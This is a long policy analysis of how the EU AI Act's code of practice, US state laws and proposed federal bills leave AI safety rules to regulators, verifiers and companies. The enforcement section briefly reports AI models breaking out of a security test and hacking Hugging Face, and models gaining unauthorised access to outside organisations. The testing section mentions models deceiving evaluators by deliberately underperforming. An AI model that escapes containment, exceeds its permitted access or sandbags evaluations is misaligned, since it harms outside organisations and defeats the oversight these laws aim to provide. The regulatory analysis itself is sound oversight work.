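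The final code mostly reflects the narrower view. It names five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but requires every signatory to analyse only four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Whether a threat to fundamental rights counts as a systemic risk depends largely on the provider's process for identifying risks.

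Companies lobbying on the drafts objected to the burden of fixed requirements to update safety documents and of giving outside evaluators time, engineering support, computing power and largely unrestricted access to models. They wanted the code to accept alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). They got some of what they wanted. The final code keeps outside evaluation, with exceptions, but Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* finds that the chairs removed detail about risk frameworks and gave more weight to general principles. The law firm suggests that the Commission may hope for a "market-led consensus" on the rest.

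By Schmidt's test of throughput legitimacy, the process did well at publishing drafts and gathering comments. It did less well at balancing interests, because of the workshops, and Article 56 does not require drafters to explain why they rejected a proposal. The process was also much faster than the work on EN 18286, probably because the chairs could decide after hearing objections, without consensus or a ballot.

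### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

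In 2026, the European Commission stated in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it.

### What the code requires of tests

A signatory must write a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and manage systemic risk across its models. For each model it then identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and puts safeguards in place. It sends the results to the AI Office in a model report, normally by the time it releases the model.

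The code sets fairly demanding standards for dangerous-capability tests. Evaluators must be scientifically rigorous enough for others to reproduce their results, and their methods must be at least state of the art. They must draw out a model's abilities as fully as the people likely to misuse it could. If criminals would give a model internet access and specialised software, for instance, testing the model without them is not enough. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that a model deceives them by underperforming. The code indicates that 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations.

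For the four specified risks, qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A signatory can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

These provisions make a half-hearted test harder to defend. Under Article 55 alone, a provider could argue that almost any serious-looking test was "state of the art". A provider that signs the code has to defend its choice of tools, effort and staff. The code does not prescribe particular tests, and what counts as "state of the art" keeps changing, but a test written into the code in July 2025 would probably have needed replacing by now.

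The code is most precise about reporting serious incidents. It turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the company must describe the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause, and state what it has done or intends to do. The code is more specific about reporting than about testing, which roughly follows the advice of Schuett and colleagues.

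### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The code lets each provider that signs it decide how much risk is acceptable, but prescribes a procedure for doing so. For each specified risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

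One provider might define a tier as "can guide a novice through making a known pathogen" and accept a model in that tier if its filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests. Another might insist on 99.99 per cent. Both could comply with the code if their reasoning was sound. The code doesn't specify the right figure or provide a formula for deriving the required level of protection from the expected number of deaths.

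The code treats security similarly. A signatory must write down which attackers its defences should stop, and the list must include insiders and outside groups not acting for a state. Whether the list must also include foreign intelligence services depends on the threats the signatory expects, given its models' capabilities.

Developers also set their own thresholds under California's SB 53, but its framework duty doesn't let any authority reject a threshold as too lax. In the EU, the provider's justification goes to the AI Office, which can reject it and require further measures. In Bovens's terms, the AI Office is a forum with power over the provider's choice. But officials have no published limit to compare that choice with, so they help set the limit each time they accept or reject a justification. If they make these decisions in confidential discussions, outsiders cannot tell what level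 of risk they have accepted.

### The guidelines on who is covered

The code applies only once a company knows that it provides a general-purpose model, and the Act's definition of such a model is vague. The Commission supplied the missing detail in guidelines published in July 2025. They use training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, as an indicator. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the main test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. Models that generate images or video from text can also qualify. The number is only indicative, so a large model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition.

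The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10^25 operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines explain how to count the operations and when a provider should know that it will pass the threshold.

They also make a company that modifies another's model a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is roughly 3.3 × 10^24, far more than most businesses use to adapt a model to their own needs. The fraction is somewhat arbitrary, and a much smaller amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. But thousands of companies adapt models, and each needs to know whether the duties apply to it. By Kaplow's reasoning, a question that comes up this often is worth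 the effort of answering precisely, even if the answer is imperfect.

The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out. A company can disagree with the one-third rule, but it would have to contest it at its own expense against the authority that can investigate and fine it.

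### Filling the gaps in the code

The code is itself open-ended in places, as an October 2026 Commission report on Commitment 8 shows. This commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its three measures require a provider to assign responsibilities, give the people concerned enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". *Global AI Governance Overview* summarises the last measure as ensuring that staff manage risk "in a healthy way", which would give a compliance officer little guidance.

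The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the first measure because "the need for clarification is greatest here". That measure divides responsibility into four parts. Risk ownership means managing a risk directly, and might fall to the executive in charge of model development. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking on them, as a chief risk officer does in a bank. Assurance is an independent check on whether the arrangements work, for example by internal auditors. Oversight is top-level supervision, usually by a board committee. The company must describe the allocation in its safety and security framework.

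The report interprets these provisions much as a court interprets a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, such as proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has its full practical effect). It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

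The official record credits the report to the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office. It names no individual authors, so it is unclear whether officials or outside experts did the analysis. The report does not amend the code, and Article 56 gives no legal effect to a document of this kind. In practice, though, following the checklist gives a provider a good answer if the AI Office asks about responsibility for risk, and a provider that departs from it should probably be ready to explain why.

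The AI Office is filling another gap by defining when an outside evaluator is qualified and independent enough. At an online workshop in July 2026, it proposed a way to score evaluators on both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations took part, selected for their experience and the quality of their work on AI governance. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants raised questions and concerns about the scoring, and the AI Office answered them in a report published in October. The AI Office says the report reflects its current views, which may change.

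Financial independence is hard to define because evaluators often depend on developers for access to models, and sometimes for payment. A strict standard could disqualify many of the people able to do the work, while a lenient one could let a company choose a friendly evaluator. The choice of standard therefore affects how much protection the code gives.

Fewer participants have been involved as the guidance has become more detailed. Around a thousand participants commented on the code, 19 organisations discussed the scoring system, and the account of the Commitment 8 report describes legal analysis and comparison with other industries but no consultation. This is probably acceptable for a checklist of management roles, since its quality depends mainly on expertise. The lack of consultation would be harder to defend if the AI Office used the same kind of document to decide which risk tiers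 are acceptable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

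The Commission first used those powers on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, then a fine if it still does not respond. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

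These questions follow the code more closely than the law. For example, Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the AI Office describes their involvement, when presenting its workshop report, as set out in Article 55(1)(b) (the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks) and specified in the code. The office appears to treat a measure from the voluntary code as part of what the law requires.

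Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects a company either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, would still have to meet the code's substance, though it could use different procedures. This is one lawyer's reading of the first round of letters, and a provider could contest it, since Article 55 allows "alternative adequate means of compliance" without making the code the test of adequacy.

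Incidents at several laboratories were a harder test. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar admission from Google in September. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. However, Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

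Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These may be the August requests, since they cover the same subjects. Both companies received the requests even though they had signed the code.

Soares and Constantin (2026) report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a model in an internal test may not yet be on any market. However, Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

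The code is clearer on this point than the Act, because the risk decisions it requires cover development. A signatory that continued developing a model whose risks it had found unacceptable would break its commitment even if it had never released the model. But a commitment in a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. If the Act does not cover internal testing, the Commission could criticise the company for breaking the commitment but could not fine it for that alone.

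The AI Office also has limited capacity to check what companies tell it. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but leave the amount to the budget procedure. To gather outside information, the Office has opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

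On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how large a risk would justify a recall, so the Commission would have to decide that in the first case it brought.

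## How American legislators hand rule-writing to regulators

The European Commission can judge a company's safety choices even where no written test exists. American legislators have been slower to give a public authority that power. California's law leaves its agencies very little to decide, while New York's creates an office that can write rules. Bills in Congress would let a federal regulator decide much more of the detail, but none had become law by early December 2026.

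### What the states leave to their agencies

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions but can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' reports of critical safety incidents, has limited power to make rules. If a federal law or guidance document sets incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, the office may adopt regulations that let developers follow the federal requirements instead. This could save a company from reporting the same incident twice.

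The power does not extend to safety frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but has to enforce each framework as the company wrote it.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) puts similar duties on developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger difference is that the act creates an office with the power to make rules, housed in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers must register with the office by 1 January 2027.

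New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days. A rule proposed in December 2026 could not complete this process before registrations are due, so the first companies to register will probably rely on the statute's text. The department is a reasonable place for the office because its staff are used to demanding documents from reluctant companies. But experience checking bank reserves will not help an official judge whether an AI model was tested thoroughly for biological weapons risks.

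The power to make rules will matter most if the first filings are disappointing. For example, if several developers describe their thresholds too vaguely to compare, New York's office could propose a rule requiring more detail, as long as the statute supported it, whereas California would need a new bill.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Congressional sponsors group it with SB 53 and RAISE among several "closely related" state statutes. It matters here mainly because a federal law could displace all three.

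### What the Commerce Department would decide

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Six representatives, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The lead sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, worked on it with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte's office describes the bill as part of a wider package called the Great American AI Act in its announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

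The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give most of the rule-making to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. California's SB 53 sets a much higher revenue threshold, so the federal bill would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, while SB 53's framework duty would not.

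The Under Secretary would have to complete three sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The first would set "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", and the second would govern the licensing of private verifiers. The third would define how large a change to a model or framework must be before the developer has to disclose it. The Under Secretary could also make rules on the format of reports and on what companies may redact from published versions.

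The minimum requirements would have to address nine matters that every framework must cover, including how a developer identifies its risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model from theft, and responds to incidents. The list closely resembles SB 53's, but the Under Secretary could at least require thresholds to be measurable or to cover particular weapons.

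It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could cap the risk itself, for instance by forbidding developers to accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe. The words "minimum requirements" could support that, but the bill applies them to frameworks, which are documents, and not directly to models. The sponsors' account, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), calls the rule-making authority "narrow", which suggests that the rules would cover what a framework must explain.

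According to that summary, frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but the bill is less clear. The section that obliges developers to write a framework lists its own requirements without mentioning the Under Secretary's, and its penalties are for violating "this section". A court would probably read that section together with the Under Secretary's requirements, which would otherwise have little purpose. But a developer facing a fine of $1 million a day would have a strong reason to argue against that reading. Legislators could prevent the dispute by adding a cross-reference.

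### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the bill covers, but may not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years and a published explanation of each decision. An increase could not take effect for at least 180 days.

The Under Secretary must aim to set the computing threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, and must account for improvements in training efficiency. Those improvements are often a reason to lower the threshold. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take a quarter of that in 2028. It would be just as capable but would fall outside the law, and the Under Secretary would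 have no way to include it.

A one-way power is plausibly meant to protect small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, and to keep attention on the newest models, where surprises are most likely. Legislators can also argue that they should decide who is regulated at all. But Congress would then have to pass a law each time the threshold needed to come down. California already has this problem with its own definitions.

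### A federal test of acceptable risk

Unlike SB 53 and the EU code, the FRONTIER Act contains a test of how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Licensed private verifiers would apply the test to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

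The test is more permissive than it may look. On the simplest reading, a risk is acceptable when *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. If a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits but could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, the risk is acceptable as long as the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent. Few people would knowingly live with a one-in-five chance of such a disaster, particularly if most of the benefits went to someone else.

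The bill does not require this arithmetic, so verifiers could give extra weight to very large harms, or discount benefits that a safer model could also provide. The Under Secretary must set "minimum requirements for assessments", and could use that power to prescribe how verifiers weigh harms and benefits. Congress would thus establish the principle that benefits can justify catastrophic risk, and leave a regulator to decide what it means in practice.

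In emergencies, the Secretary of Commerce would make a related judgment about whether a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. After finding such a risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model, even if it is used only inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

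The Secretary must give the facts and main reasons for a final order in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment must apply them before the Secretary makes the finding. This is a sensible safeguard against arbitrary orders, but it gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, because a Secretary who has published none has less to prove.

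### One rule, step by step

Every regulation under the bill would have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (5 U.S.C. § 553). An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and gives reasons for the final rule.

Suppose the Under Secretary wanted every framework to state the highest yearly probability of a catastrophic incident that the developer would accept. This would let outsiders compare how much risk different companies tolerate, though it would not cap the risk.

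Officials would first draft the rule. If it was significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs would review it before publication, under a 1993 executive order. If it was also among the most costly rules, the agency would have to estimate its costs and benefits. The agency could estimate the cost of the extra risk analysis fairly easily, but the benefit would be much harder to estimate because it depends on how far disclosure would change developers' behaviour and how likely a catastrophe was to begin with.

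The agency would then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or a description of the issues. In it, officials would have to explain why a power over "minimum requirements" lets them demand a probability. Courts also expect an agency to disclose the technical studies it relied on, so that critics can challenge them. If the Under Secretary believed developers could estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten, for example, the agency would have to publish the evidence.

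This would be awkward for frontier AI, because some of the best evidence would come from confidential tests. The bill exempts verifiers' reports to the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests, and publishing details of a biological weapons test may be dangerous. The agency could release a summary, but a biologist outside government could not check conclusions drawn from data only officials had seen.

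Anyone may comment, including foreign companies and private citizens. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 60 days for an important rule. In its comments, a developer might object that the numbers would be guesses presented as measurements. A safety group might reply that companies already make the same guess whenever they release a model, and that the rule should also require them to show their reasoning.

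Officials must consider the comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In practice, this statement can run to hundreds of pages because courts expect an answer to every significant objection. The agency would have to respond to the complaint about guesswork by explaining why a rough number was still useful or by changing the rule, perhaps to allow a range. If nobody could have foreseen the changed rule from the proposal, the agency would have to ask for comments again.

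The final rule would normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule. Congress can begin to overturn it during that time. Section 553 also lets any interested person petition the agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. A researcher who later showed that the stated probabilities were meaningless could ask the agency to repeal the rule, though the agency could refuse.

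Unlike the drafters of the EU code, an American agency has to explain why it rejected a serious objection, and a court can send the rule back if the explanation is poor. Having to give reasons that a court may review is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than consultation alone.

Agencies can avoid most of this work. Section 553 allows an agency to skip the procedure for "good cause". It also exempts interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads the law, and general statements of policy, which explain how it intends to use its powers. The Under Secretary could therefore publish guidance recommending that companies state a probability. The guidance would not bind them, but a cautious company might follow it anyway, much as companies in the EU have reason to follow the Commission's guidelines.

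### CAISI and voluntary guidance

The US government already has experts who test frontier models. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and research agency in the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers and publishes guidance, but it cannot make a company accept a test or follow the guidance.

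CAISI's lack of power has some advantages. A developer may be franker with an agency that cannot fine it, and CAISI can revise a document without a rulemaking. But a company can stop cooperating just when a test would embarrass it. CAISI's existence also depends largely on decisions within the executive branch. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

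CAISI's guidance could still become important under the FRONTIER Act. A developer's framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" national and international approaches, and a test protocol published by a federal agency would be an obvious candidate. A company that ignored the protocol would have to explain why to its auditor. This would resemble how technical standards gain force in Europe, but without a formal citation or a presumption of conformity.

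The July bill does not set out that relationship. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill provides little for the body that would carry it out and does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary would need people who can run and judge dangerous-capability tests, and CAISI is the natural place to find them. Without a clear link between the two, the Commerce Department could end up with a regulator that has too few experts, while the experts at CAISI have no power.

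Several legislators want the federal government to have a stronger role in testing AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, included this in the principles she released in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### The November proposals

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that answered some of the criticism. The July bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce alone appoint the Under Secretary who would head the new office, but the revision requires Senate confirmation. It also adds corrective orders, which would let the regulator tell a developer to fix a problem without having to show that there is an emergency. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

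The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft by the two representatives proposed overriding state laws for three years. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

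The word "new" made the effect on those laws uncertain. If it left existing duties in force, the three states could have kept their laws but might have been unable to strengthen them. California's yearly review of its definitions would then have been much less useful, and New York's office could have been barred from making new rules soon after it opened. Under the revised bill, a state that thinks the federal requirements are too weak can add to them, though companies would then have more than one set of rules to follow.

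On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The outline includes required safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Beyer invited experts to comment further before the sponsors finished the text.

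A discussion draft of SAFE followed about two weeks later and would give CAISI very different powers from those it has now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with the revised FRONTIER Act and with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced at about the same time. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The government would set safety standards that models had to meet, and the Secretary of Commerce could block an unacceptably dangerous release.

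One clause would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Another would let it require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These would be among the largest gaps that any legislature has left an AI regulator to fill. CAISI would have to decide how fast is too fast and how much oversight is meaningful, and its decisions could determine a company's whole research programme.

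The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues judge the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. So although its regulator would have a confirmed head and could issue corrective orders, it would have less control over the acceptable level of risk than CAISI would have under SAFE.

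### Whether regulators can do the work

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), the groups argue that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. This is a good argument against leaving the rules to developers, but it does not show that a federal agency would write better ones.

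Staffing is the most immediate obstacle. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary charge fees, but only to cover the cost of registering developers. Congress would have to appropriate the money for writing three sets of rules in 180 days, licensing verifiers and reviewing incident reports. The SAFE AI Act would need even more people because it would place evaluators inside each company, which the EU's thinly staffed AI Office does not have to do.

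Supporters can reply, in line with Schuett and colleagues, that a regulator can judge safety practices it could not have designed, and that the FRONTIER Act would leave much of the testing to verifiers. This reply is weaker for SAFE, which has the government set the standards and run the tests itself. It also does not apply to the first FRONTIER rules, which the new office would have to write before it had assessed anyone.

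Rulemaking is also slow. White House review alone may take up to 90 days for a proposed rule and another 90 for the final one. Two full reviews would use up the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows, leaving no time for comments. Reviews are often quicker, but the deadline would still be very tight. SAFE's schedule is more realistic, since most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

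The alternatives have also been slow. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines by far more than a few months, and Congress has been no quicker. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. A regulator that took a year to write a rule would miss the FRONTIER deadline but still compare well with both.

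The FRONTIER Act would also limit the damage from delays in rule-writing. Unlike the EU, which postponed its duties for high-risk systems, the bill would require developers to publish frameworks within a year of its becoming law, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the minimum requirements. In that case, companies would fill the gaps themselves until the requirements were ready.

Political control is a harder problem, partly because people disagree about whether it is a problem at all. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but could overrule the advice. The Secretary serves at the President's pleasure and could spare a favoured company or punish an unfriendly one. The written findings, the hearing and the courts protect against unjustified orders but offer almost no protection against a Secretary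 who decides to do nothing. Senate confirmation of the office's head would help keep out an unqualified candidate, but it takes place before the official has made any decisions.

This political influence is mostly a drawback when the question is about test methods. However, an official who answers to an elected president has a better claim than a committee of specialists to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should bear. A later administration could reverse the decision, but section 553 would require it to propose the change, take comments and explain its reasons.

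The current administration has already acted without a frontier safety statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR's licensing scheme in effect formalizes the government's existing approach to releases, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This approach is far quicker than rulemaking, but Congress has passed no law setting out what would justify refusing a release, how long a refusal may last, or what the government must prove. The July FRONTIER Act at least tried to specify these things for emergency orders.

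Companies will lobby whoever writes the rules. They can afford to answer every technical question in a proposed rule, and officials who depend on them for information, or hope to work for them later, may come to see the problem as they do. Notice-and-comment puts the companies' written arguments on a public record where opponents can answer them, though it does not remove the companies' advantage. Legislatures are open to the same pressure, as California's cuts to SB 53 showed.

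## When companies and licensed private verifiers supply the content

Until a regulator or standards body fills in the details of a safety law, the most specific account of what the law requires is usually one a company has written for itself. Several American proposals would still leave much of this work to private organizations, but would give a large role to outside verifiers licensed by the government.

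### How a company's document comes to define the law

In June 2026 Just Security described how companies come to supply the content of a rule. A legislature requires something general, such as accuracy or fairness, and expects another body to define it. That body is late or never acts. Companies still have to document their compliance, so each chooses its own measure and records the choice. When somebody is harmed, a court or regulator needs a benchmark for judging the company's conduct, and the company's record may be the only detailed one available.

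US hiring law is the article's most developed example. The 1978 federal guidelines explained how to compare pass rates between groups, how large a gap was a problem, and what kind of study showed that a test predicted job performance. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a group's pass rate is suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer can apply this rule to a written test fairly easily. But a machine-learning tool may rank applicants without a pass mark, and its vendor may update it every few weeks. Someone has to decide where on the ranking a "pass" begins and whether last year's study covers this year's version. Just Security argues that the companies running these tools are making these decisions themselves, in internal documents.

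A court does not have to accept their answers. Judges interpret the statute, and a rejected applicant can bring an expert who proposes a different measure. Even a common industry practice can fail in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the trade did without them. Just Security concedes that what companies write "may not survive judicial or regulatory review".

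So the dispute starts from the company's document, which has an advantage because the company has the data and an opponent must build an alternative from outside. Judges also get few chances to reject the document. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that very few US injury lawsuits reach trial, so few produce a ruling that guides later ones.

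The statute also affects how far an authority can depart from the document. Just Security proposes a useful test of whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53's framework duty fails this test on risk thresholds, but Article 55 of the AI Act passes in principle because the AI Office can reject a provider's approach.

### What OpenAI's framework settles

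OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of how a company fills the gaps itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the version then in force, and the frameworks of eleven other companies, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management.

OpenAI's answer on how to run a dangerous-capability test was among the best in the industry. It described several ways of drawing out a model's full abilities and sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, was even measurable. A model would cross it by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But outsiders would struggle to check this, because only OpenAI knows how fast its internal work is going.

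OpenAI's answer on acceptable risk was much less complete. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Its threshold is also far higher than California's. An accident that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm". xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so two companies filling the same gap chose figures at least ten times apart.

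OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reached the Critical level. For models at the High level, it listed "potential safeguards" without promising to use them, and it did not specify how well it must protect a model from theft. It left those decisions to its own judgment at the time.

### How twelve frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to publish one. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (through security and safeguards, for example) and governing the process. On each criterion a company could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we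 will". Two researchers gave the initial scores and two more reviewed them.

| Company | Governance (%) | Treatment (%) | Analysis (%) | Identification (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
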